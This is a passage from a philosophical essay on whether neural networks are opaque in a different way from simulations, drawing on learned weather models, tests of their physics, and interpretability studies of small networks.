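where b is the forecast, o the observation, and σ_b and σ_o their typical errors. If the forecast is 10 degrees with an error of 1 degree, and a thermometer shows 12 degrees with an error of 0.5, K is 0.8 and the analysis is 11.6 degrees. In a remote place that no observation informs, the analysis is simply the forecast. ECMWF's method does this for the whole atmosphere at once. The numerical model behind ERA5 has cells about 31 kilometres wide and uses parametrisations, so the training data contain the effects of both its equations and its approximations.

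How well the networks forecast depends heavily on their training data. The American weather agency NOAA also runs learned systems, and Daryl Kleist of NOAA attributes much of their gain in skill to training on analyses, which come mainly from older numerical systems (Jacobs, *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*).

A change to the equations can also make a learned system worse. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS for May 2026, its changes, which included better treatment of snow on sea ice, altered the analyses that the AIFS starts from. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, found that the existing AIFS did worse with the new analyses. They retrained it with five months of trial data from the new IFS mixed into the older data. After retraining, the error in Arctic temperatures near the ground, measured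 against each version's own analysis, was still up to 30 per cent higher than before. Measured against observations, the ensemble version still generally did better there than the new IFS.

The people who improved the IFS knew which part of the program to change, as the ICON-A researchers did with their cloud formula. Chantry and colleagues could only give the network more data, which changed what the whole network had learned.

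Learned forecasting does not have to depend on a simulation's equations, though it commonly does through ERA5. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a version of the AIFS trained only on gridded observations, with no reanalysis. It starts each forecast from the last 30 hours of satellite, balloon, aircraft and surface measurements, read in six-hour windows, instead of from an analysis. In November 2026 it was a real-time prototype, not an operational system.

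GraphCast and the AIFS forecast better than the IFS by most measures, and some of their behaviour differs from that of any numerical model. They have therefore learned more than a copy of the model used to produce their training data, so their users cannot tell what they have learned just from knowing that model.

### Equations with a learned remainder

NeuralGCM, built by a team led by Google Research, uses equations for the large-scale motion of the air and a neural network for the rest. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) describe the equation solver they wrote in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. The network, which has about 31 million weights, processes one vertical column of the atmosphere at a time. Its inputs are the column's wind, temperature and moisture, their horizontal gradients, the sunlight, the sea temperature and the sea ice. It outputs rates of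 change, which the solver adds to its own.

The solver is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would alter the forecast days later. This let Kochkov and colleagues train the network with the solver running, lengthening the forecasts from six hours to five days during training. Earlier hybrids usually joined a solver to a separately trained network, and the combination was often unstable.

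On 732 forecasts for 2020, NeuralGCM and GraphCast were the most accurate systems for the first one to three days. An ensemble version of NeuralGCM had lower errors than ECMWF's numerical ensemble for almost all quantities and lead times up to 15 days, although its grid was much coarser. Given historical sea temperatures, NeuralGCM also simulated a realistic climate. A one-year run produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in ERA5. But only 22 of 37 runs remained stable for 40 years, and with the sea 4 degrees warmer, the results differed from what climate scientists expect.

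### Testing whether the networks hold the physics

Moldovan and colleagues report that an earlier version of the AIFS often forecast negative rainfall, and more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. They removed both errors by adding constraints to the last layer of the network, which now replaces negative amounts with zero and calculates convective rain as a share between 0 and 1 of the total. When they retrained the network without the constraint on total rainfall, most of the improvement in the rain forecasts disappeared.

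They then looked at the numbers that the constraint sets to zero. These were strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain, although nobody had specified this pattern. Moldovan and colleagues think that the network uses the negative numbers to distinguish "no rain" from "rain", which would explain why the constraint makes the task easier.

A subtler test of geostrophic balance compares the forecast wind with the wind that the forecast pressure field implies. Kochkov and colleagues found that GraphCast's error in the vertical structure of this balance grew with lead time. NeuralGCM stayed closer to ERA5 and got only slightly worse in the first few days, while HRES was closer still.

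Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather, a learned system from 2023, in situations that never occur in its training data. They started from a steady, time-averaged atmosphere, which should stay unchanged until disturbed, then added local disturbances and observed their speed and shape. In one of their four experiments, they added a constant source of heat in the tropics. The network produced both effects that theory predicts: a particular pattern of winds near the source, called the Matsuno–Gill response, and large waves that spread towards the poles.

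This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than a list of past weather patterns. Nobody had programmed it with how air responds to heating, and it could not have memorised an averaged atmosphere. But the experiments tested only behaviour that Hakim and Masanam knew to look for, and the same network failed a different test.

### The missing butterfly effect

In the atmosphere, a tiny disturbance should grow very fast, first in thunderstorms and then at larger and larger scales, until after about two weeks even the largest weather systems become unpredictable. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather several times from very slightly different starting conditions, and the differences between the forecasts grew only slowly. If the real atmosphere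 behaved this way, ever better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

They repeated the test on more systems in 2026. For Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, the reference was ICON, a German numerical model, at grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 kilometres. Every system made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, with starting states whose differences were a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. Four of the six AI-based systems, which also included FourCastNet and GenCast, have published weight counts in their comparison:

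| System | Type | Grid | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | learned | 0.25° | 260 million | ERA5 |
| Aurora | learned | 0.25° | 1.3 billion | simulations, forecasts and analyses |
| GraphCast | learned | 0.25° | 37 million | ERA5, then IFS analyses |
| NeuralGCM | hybrid | 0.7° | 31 million | ERA5 |

None of the six reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, small differences did not grow quickly. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise, and in some cases the result depended on whether the forecast ran on a CPU or a GPU. The models' size and architecture made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspected that the cause was the analyses used for training.

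The fault does little harm to current forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect will dominate only when errors in the starting state fall to about a tenth of what they are now. The fault matters more to anyone who uses a learned system to study how predictable the atmosphere is.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested the suspicion on data simulated from known equations. They used the Lorenz 96 system, a simple stand-in for the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss. Half learned to predict forwards in time and half backwards, from data that contained either all the variables or only the slow ones, at three time intervals.

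Networks trained on the full data behaved much like the equations, with fast-growing errors. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast those variables about seven times more accurately, but they did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Errors in a chaotic system grow roughly like e^(λt), and for these networks λ was about an eighth of its true value, so an error took about eight times as long to grow tenfold. The networks had learned the average influence of the fast variables on the slow ones, but not the rapid error growth that the fast variables cause.

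A network trained on ERA5 to predict the past also learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. Numerical models cannot run backwards, because friction and mixing damp the smallest patterns fastest, so in reverse the smallest errors grow explosively. Yet the network's predictions stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like the effect but was useful for only 2.0 days. They attribute both changes to the finer time resolution. Part of the drop in useful forecast length may have a simpler cause, since the 1-hour version runs 24 times as often and adds errors each time. The Lorenz experiment is better evidence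 because it also varied which variables the networks were given.

These results weaken the idea that users know what a network learned if they know the simulation that produced its training data. In the Lorenz experiment, the equations were known completely, but the networks that forecast best had learned a different system.

### Storms beyond the record

A network may also fail on events more extreme than those in its training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested it on category 5 storms. It could not forecast these storms, but its forecasts of global weather were about as good as before, so someone who looked only at the global scores would have missed the failure. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill there, apparently because it had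 learned from similar storms elsewhere.

Other tests have had mixed results. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather was better than numerical models at forecasting cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024, but worse on the rare tracks that turn suddenly. However, Moldovan and colleagues show that the AIFS forecast the record snowfall on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS, although its training data contained nothing comparable. This is a single event, and the AIFS generally forecasts too little heavy rain.

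The newest comparison, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), covers 178 tropical cyclones and three systems that forecast a range of outcomes, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN. The operational systems among them had a larger advantage over ECMWF's numerical ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The strength of their storms stayed close to that in ERA5, even after further training on the starting states of HRES, but the relation between wind and pressure followed HRES. The two training sets had therefore shaped different properties of the same storms, and it took a separate study to find this out.

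### What the hybrid does to the line

People who use GraphCast or the AIFS face both kinds of opacity. They cannot follow the computation, and they do not fully know which regularities the weights encode. ECMWF's engineers can name every input and output variable, but they could not say in advance that the forecasts would contain negative rain or that small errors would grow too slowly. Researchers have filled some of these gaps in knowledge by thinking of the right tests, but there is no list of the tests that remain.

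NeuralGCM is also how-opaque, but its what-opacity is narrower. Its solver handles the transport of air and water, so researchers can separate what the wind brought into a column of air from what happened inside it. But they cannot distinguish rain from evaporation, as Kochkov and colleagues acknowledge, because the network calculates only the net change in water. If a column loses 3 millimetres of water, 3 may have fallen as rain with no evaporation, or 5 may have fallen while 2 evaporated.

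Boge's premises about simulations and about networks are therefore both true of this program. Its makers wrote a concept of the atmosphere into the equations, and they decided before training that the network's output would stand for the effect of processes too small for the grid. But nobody gave a meaning to the network's 31 million weights. GraphCast has only about 6 million more, and the difference between the two programs is that more of GraphCast's forecast depends on its weights.

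Boge could answer that the line still exists within the program, with the solver on one side and the network on the other. This is largely right, but the two sides are not independent. Because the researchers trained the network with the solver running, its output can also compensate for errors that the solver makes on a coarse grid, much as a tuned cloud parameter can compensate for an error in another part of a climate model. The network may also affect whether the model reproduces the butterfly effect. ICON with 20-kilometre cells reproduces it although its thunderstorms come from a parametrisation, and so does PlaSim, a simpler numerical model with 300-kilometre cells. NeuralGCM also solves equations for the large-scale motion but does not reproduce the effect. The network is the most obvious explanation, though these models differ in other ways.

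Modellers also choose where to draw the line between the equations and the network. In the IFS, F is a sum of named contributions, so a forecaster can check how much came from turbulence and how much from thunderstorms. In NeuralGCM, the network outputs only a total. Kochkov and colleagues note that modellers could put a physics-based calculation of radiation back into the program and leave the rest to the network. Users would then know how much of the heating came from radiation, but not how much of the rest came from clouds, rain or turbulence.

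## Whether what a network learned can be found out afterwards

People who use NeuralGCM do not know what its weights stand for, but they may be able to find out by studying the trained network. Opacity in Humphreys's sense can end, so what-opacity is temporary if researchers can recover what networks have learned. They have done this for some small networks, but other attempts have failed or produced several answers.

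### Attribution, symbolic regression and reverse-engineering

Attribution methods divide the responsibility for one answer among the inputs. Integrated gradients, the method that Senior and colleagues used on their protein network, gives input i the share

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x)

where x is the actual input, x′ the neutral one and f the function that the network computes. The shares add up to the change in the output. Suppose f multiplies two inputs, whose values are 2 and 3, and the neutral value of both is 0. Each input then has a share of 3, and the output is 6. But a function that adds 1.5 times the first input to the second also gives 6, with the same two shares. Researchers can therefore learn from attribution which inputs mattered for an answer, but not what the network did with them. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable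 Machine Learning in Physics*, call an interpretation local if it concerns a single data point in this way.

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces the output of a network, or of one part of it. A program builds formulas from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication, and compares their results with the network's. For the oscillator network with 1,218 parameters, it might find something like new v = 0.998v − 0.04x, which a physicist would recognise as a spring with friction. The search takes a lot of computation, because even ten symbols allow ten billion strings of length ten. The program also has to favour short formulas, since one with 1,218 constants would be as hard to understand as the network.

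Researchers who reverse-engineer a network examine its weights and internal activity to find the steps by which it reaches an answer. One tool is the probe, a simple model used to calculate a quantity, such as the strength of friction, from the activity of the hidden units. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by removing or replacing part of the network's activity and seeing how the answers change, a method called ablation.

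### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer almost completely. They had trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 112. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network quickly learned these pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it began to get those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

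Nanda and colleagues noticed regular waves in the weights and in the activity of the hidden units. They worked out that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. For a frequency k, it turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, and does the same with b. It then combines them according to a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

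and a similar rule for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score that is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

The network uses five frequencies. With only one, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. The following scores, which give all the frequencies equal weight, compare the correct answer with an answer that is 8 too high:

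| Frequency k | Correct answer | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.395 |

This formula, with five fitted weights, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. It also had a lower loss than the network, which suggests that the unexplained 5 per cent did not help the network add.

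A good fit alone would not prove that the network works this way, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy. Nanda and colleagues then left the hidden units unchanged but blocked the ten signals, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, through which these units influence the scores. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

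The researchers also tracked how the algorithm formed during training. They measured how well the unfinished network would do with only the five frequencies, and found that the algorithm formed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, before the results on new pairs improved. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the study to show that reverse-engineering can reveal how a network learns as well as how it processes information. In this case, reducing what-opacity also reduced how-opacity, since the researchers had to know what the network had learned before they could measure how the algorithm formed.

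Other researchers trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, on the same task. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that it used the same method and that interventions on its weights confirmed this. But Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network on one task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also warns that some other operations modulo a number would be difficult to analyze exactly, because not all of them have an analytical algorithm.

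### A law of gravitation from recorded orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied symbolic regression to a network trained on the real solar system. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA database, at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years for testing. Their graph network has a node for each body and a connection for each of the 465 pairs. For every pair, a neural network calculates an interaction from the distance and direction between the two bodies. To get a body's acceleration, the program adds up the interactions that act on it and divides the sum by a number specific to that body. Training adjusts the neural network and the number for every body except the Sun, whose number is fixed at 1.

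The design therefore included much of the physics. Dividing by a number specific to each body is Newton's second law, a = F/m, with the number as the mass. The researchers also made the interactions on the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. They did not specify how the interaction depends on distance or how heavy any body is.

The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2 per cent, and its learned numbers differed from the true masses by 9.1 per cent on average. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the pair interaction. The program scored each candidate formula by how much accuracy it gained for its extra length. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the winner was

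**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. Lemos and colleagues put the formula in the place of the neural network and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error to 1.6 per cent. The resulting orbits matched the three test years about as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

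The masses were least accurate for bodies that have little influence on others. A body's own mass, M₁, cancels out of its acceleration because it appears in the force, which the program then divides by M₁. Its mass can therefore be inferred only from its pull on its neighbours, and Venus, for example, has no moon to pull on.

The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, so it cannot be an exact description of what the network had learned. The network had learned an approximation to the law, and the search for a short formula removed the network's errors. This helps a physicist who wants a law of nature, but anyone relying on the network itself would need to know about its errors, which the formula omits.

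### Good predictions without the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated sequences of orbital positions, each from a different solar system, without building in any mechanics. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and had the network predict which interval came next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

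To find out what the network had learned, they gave it small amounts of data on new tasks and examined how it generalised. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn any quantity that follows from the masses, positions and velocities, such as the force on a planet. When they gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

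They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to five samples of its answers. Each sample produced a different formula, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five formulas did not include distance. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law every time from the answers of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

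Part of this failure may come from the data. In the simulations, the planets do not pull on one another and the Sun's motion is negligible, so a planet's mass has no visible effect on any orbit. The network could not have learned these masses, but the comparison model received them. The missing masses cannot explain the poor force predictions in our solar system, because there the researchers had rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose orbits depend on both masses, and symbolic regression again gave a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it used separate rules of thumb for different data rather than one law.

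Their test shows how a network adapts to a new task, which may differ from how it did the original one. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, therefore looked inside the same network, whose weights Vafa and colleagues had published. The network represents each interval of a coordinate by a list of 768 numbers. These numbers start out random, so nothing in them initially shows that interval 3,001 is next to interval 3,000. After training, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to estimate positions from the lists and reached an R² of only 0.86, so that a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network without an accurate map of positions cannot reliably calculate distances, let alone forces.

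They then trained transformers on a simpler version of the task, with one planet and a fixed time step. These networks received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and the researchers added noise to the inputs during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With a linear probe, they looked for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its longer and shorter axes:

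| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to predict the next one through the force, because for a short time step Δt

next **r** ≈ 2**r** − previous **r** − Δt² × GM**r**/r³

and only the last term requires any physics. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton explained planetary orbits by a force. These networks also predicted more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

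Liu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose network can contain the Newtonian force, but only when its designers withhold information that would let it do better by another method. Their evidence is weaker than Nanda and colleagues' because it comes from probes. The force and the ellipse both follow from the same orbit, so a probe can partly recover either one even from a network that uses only the other. This may be why the lower values in the table are still about 0.9. Vafa and colleagues make the general point that when a probe can read several descriptions of the data from a network, it cannot show which one the network uses.

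### Whether there is one correct explanation

Even for addition modulo a number, networks do not always use the method that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks and found two algorithms. One, the Clock, adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 after a full turn, so 8 + 6 gives 2 o'clock.

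A network that uses the Pizza finds the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers. For 8 and 6 this point lies towards 7 o'clock, and for 0 and 2 it lies towards 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have their halfway points on the line through 1 and 7, and every other sum has its own line, so the line determines the answer. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 4 and 10, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. The network therefore needs more than one frequency.

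The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of their networks and the strength of attention, the mechanism in transformers that sets how much each input contributes. They found abrupt switches between the two algorithms as these settings changed. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm, and some used both algorithms. So researchers who know the task, the data and the training method may still not know which algorithm a network learned until they examine it.

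McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only one number belongs to both groups. Since 113 is prime, there are no exact groups of this kind, but each frequency of a network produces an approximate one. In the first table, for example, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes between answers that are 8 apart. Both the Clock and the Pizza combine several such groups until only one answer fits well.

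From this account, McCracken and colleagues derived how many frequencies a network needs. If it has m random frequencies with equal weight, the correct answer beats every other answer by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, when

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the number of possible answers. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. Because the number grows only with the logarithm of n, much larger tasks should need only a few more. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this trend for both algorithms and for networks without attention, over a wide range of n.

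Whether the explanation is unique thus depends on how detailed it is. The Clock and the Pizza differ in their individual steps but are the same at a more abstract level. The abstract account predicts the number of frequencies, so its fit to both algorithms isn't just a result of vagueness. But it has to leave out how a network combines the two numbers, which someone would need to know to predict when the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

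The internal variables can similarly be explained in more than one way. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a network that learned to model gravity with two internal variables. Each combined the distance r and the velocity v, for example as 2r + v and r − v, so r and v can be calculated from the two variables. The network also captured the correct dynamics in these variables. Physicists prefer r and v because they measure and think in those terms, and the researchers recognised the combinations by comparing them with r and v. Lemos and colleagues likewise describe the results of their search as candidates rather than as a single perfect equation, and the results depend on how the score weighs accuracy against length.

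### Whether researchers need the concept beforehand

Wetzel and colleagues distinguish between verifying that a network has learned a concept and discovering which concept it has learned. Verification is usually easier, and most successes so far have been at least partly verification. Vafa and colleagues must specify a candidate, such as Newtonian mechanics, before they can test for it, which they list as a limitation of their method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their probes.

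A probe's result can change when the researcher describes the same concept slightly differently. Vafa and colleagues mention an example from networks trained on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white tiles. When other researchers used probes to look for the state of the board, the result depended on whether they described it in the standard way or relative to the player whose turn it was. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher looked for the right information in the wrong form.

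Researchers can also find that their first guess about what a network learned is wrong and try another. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to continue Othello games. To test whether it represented a game as a sequence of boards, they assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 for uninformative answers to 1 for perfect ones, it scored 0.70, but so did a transformer that had not been trained on any games. The researchers then suspected that networks keep only the information they need to choose a legal move. When they trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its board were frequently the same as on the real one. They had found something the network learned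 instead of the whole board, but they had to guess what it was before they could test for it.

Nanda and colleagues came across the waves without first hypothesizing that their network used trigonometry, and could interpret them because mathematicians had studied such waves for two centuries. McCracken and colleagues went further and defined a new concept, the approximate coset, for the groups of answers that their networks distinguish. So researchers do not need to know beforehand what a network has learned, but they need existing concepts from which to build a description. Describing what a network has learned is harder when it concerns a phenomenon nobody understands, because there may be no suitable concept and no correct answer to check the explanation against.

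Large language models present a further problem, because there may be no compact description of most of what they do. Researchers can find some familiar structures in them. Liu and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found a map of the world by projecting a model's internal representations onto a suitable plane. But such a map explains only a small part of what the model does. Vafa and colleagues cite a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb. A researcher could list the rules, but a list of thousands would be as hard to take in as a long calculation.

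### Knowing afterwards and knowing from the start

Someone who doubts that what-opacity is a separate kind of opacity can argue that networks and simulations differ only in when people learn what the numbers mean, before the first run or after it. Once Nanda and colleagues had published their explanation, anyone could write a program that adds with five cosines and know the purpose of every line.

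Boge can accept that researchers sometimes overcome what-opacity. His argument requires only that people who have just trained a network typically lack knowledge that the makers of a simulation already have. Gaining this knowledge takes a separate research project, which may not succeed.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) illustrates this contrast with the four colour theorem, which implies that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that checked 1,834 cases. No person could check the whole computation, but Appel and Haken could in principle say which case the program was checking at any moment and how it was searching for a colouring. If they had trained a network to assess the same cases, they could have said which case it was processing, but not how it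 reached its result.

A program is wrong if it does not do what its author meant, whereas an explanation of a network is wrong if the network does not behave as the explanation implies. This has already happened in research on modular arithmetic. McCracken and colleagues recount that researchers extended the explanation by Nanda and colleagues to networks that combine permutations (ways of reordering a list) and took it to be universal. Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm.

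The contrast is weaker for tuned simulations, because modellers also have to investigate what a parameter such as the fall-speed factor has come to include, though its name at least gives them a first hypothesis. Lemos and colleagues had the same advantage because they designed their network so that one number per body could serve as its mass. Recovering what a model has learned works best when people have specified part of its meaning in advance.

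Sometimes scientists do not have to recover what a network learned, because they can check what it produces. Duede and Davey propose that mathematicians let an opaque network write a formal proof and then check every step with a transparent program. The mathematicians would know that the theorem is true without knowing how the network found the proof. Similarly, Lemos and colleagues tested the gravitation formula directly against three years of orbits, so a physicist who uses it can ignore the network. This does not work for the Higgs classifier, which produces only a score for each collision. Physicists can test how often its scores are right, but to learn what it picked up beyond the seven masses, they would have to study the network or the simulated collisions.

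## Difference in kind or difference in degree

Finding out what a network learned takes different work from checking a long calculation. Boge takes these tasks to involve two kinds of opacity, while his critics think networks just have more of the same kind. To decide who is right, we need to know what makes two cases of opacity differ in kind rather than degree.

### Four tests

Two people may be unable to say what a text contains for quite different reasons. One has a book of a million pages in plain English. The other has the surviving inscriptions in Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete that nobody can read, although all of them together would fill only a few pages. The two cases differ in four ways, and each difference supplies a test:

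1. *Something different is unknown.* The reader of the long book doesn't know which words are on most of its pages. The scholar of Linear A can see every sign but doesn't know what the signs mean.
2. *The ignorance has a different source.* The book is too long, whereas the people who could read Linear A are dead.
3. *More time and memory would not remove it.* A reader who never tired or forgot anything could finish the book. The same reader could learn every Linear A inscription by heart and still not understand them.
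4. *It needs different remedies.* A hundred people can share out the book. Scholars of Linear A would be helped most by an inscription with a translation.

On Boge's account, a simulation resembles the long book and a network resembles Linear A. Real cases don't always fit this contrast neatly, and the tests can give conflicting results. Different remedies are weak evidence of a difference in kind by themselves, since two methods can address the same ignorance, like the two ways of finding the friction in a network trained on the damped oscillator. Even an opacity that passes all four tests need not be new, since Linear A passes them and became unreadable long before computers existed. For deep learning to be opaque in a new way, its opacity must differ in kind from that of simulation and also be absent from older methods.

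### One scale for every method

Beisbart (2021) defines a method's opacity by how difficult it is for average scientists to know and understand why an outcome arises, when they have built a simulation or an experiment and used it for the first time. This definition puts all methods on one scale. He calls a method opaque without qualification if it is more opaque than a standard that depends on the context. He leaves open to what extent machine learning is more opaque than simulation.

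Beisbart distinguishes knowing why an outcome arose from understanding why. The climate model HadCM3's prediction of a 0.44-metre sea-level rise can be explained in three ways. One describes the electrical events in the computer, and another describes the calculations. Both are far too detailed for anyone to know. The third refers to the model's starting state and equations. A scientist can know this third explanation, and so know why the model predicted 0.44 metres, but still not understand why. Understanding also requires being able to say how the number would change if the model were different.

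The predictions of the oscillator network with 1,218 parameters also have an electrical and a computational explanation, but nobody can explain them in terms of springs and friction. The researcher can say only that training made the network's answers resemble the recordings. So scientists may not know why a network produced an outcome, whereas they often know this for a simulation even when they don't fully understand the outcome. The network is simply more opaque on Beisbart's scale, but the reason is that one of the three explanations is missing.

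San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, derives degrees of opacity from Humphreys's own definition, although most philosophers treat opacity as something a process either has or lacks. The definition mentions a person, a time and a process, and San Pedro argues that opacity can vary with each. The oscillator run is less opaque to a programmer who has checked half of it than it was to her the day before. It is more opaque to a colleague who has not started checking, and a climate simulation is more opaque to both of them than the run is. When opacity is essential, meaning that a person's nature prevents them from knowing everything relevant, it cannot fall below a certain level for that person, however much they learn.

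However, a single scale of opacity can hide differences in kind. Suppose one team needs a year to find out why HadCM3 predicted 0.44 metres, by running many variants of the model, and another needs a year to find out what a network learned about the weather. The simulation and the network would be equally difficult to understand, but the teams would have learned different sorts of things by different means.

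### What the word "opacity" covers

In a later paper, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) collects complaints from scientists and commentators, for example that researchers struggle to predict accurately what a machine-learning model will do. He compares these complaints to symptoms of an illness and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis. He concludes that it is one of several causes. Another is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

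So "opacity" can be an umbrella term for all the difficulties, or it can name one specific problem that does much to explain them. If it is an umbrella term, simulations and networks are both opaque, and Boge's claim means that networks add another difficulty. If it names one problem, the answer depends on which problem we choose. If we choose the length of the computation, networks are not opaque in a new way. If we choose the lack of a higher-level description, networks are opaque, but a simulation that solves well-understood equations may not be.

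The philosopher Hajo Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some people use "opacity" for a property of an AI system and others for the situation of the people who deal with it. In his view, how transparent a model is depends mainly on the purpose of the modelling and only partly on how the model computes. Around 1950, for example, the economist Bill Phillips built a machine in which water flowing through tubes represented money flowing through an economy. Its users could see what each part represented because Phillips had built it to be understood. Engineers who want a network to sort photographs are not trying to make it understandable in this way.

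Purpose affects how opaque a network is by shaping its design. The general-purpose oscillator network does not become clearer when somebody decides to learn about friction from it. That person has to study the network or build a different one, such as the network with a narrow middle layer in which one unit came to represent the damping factor.

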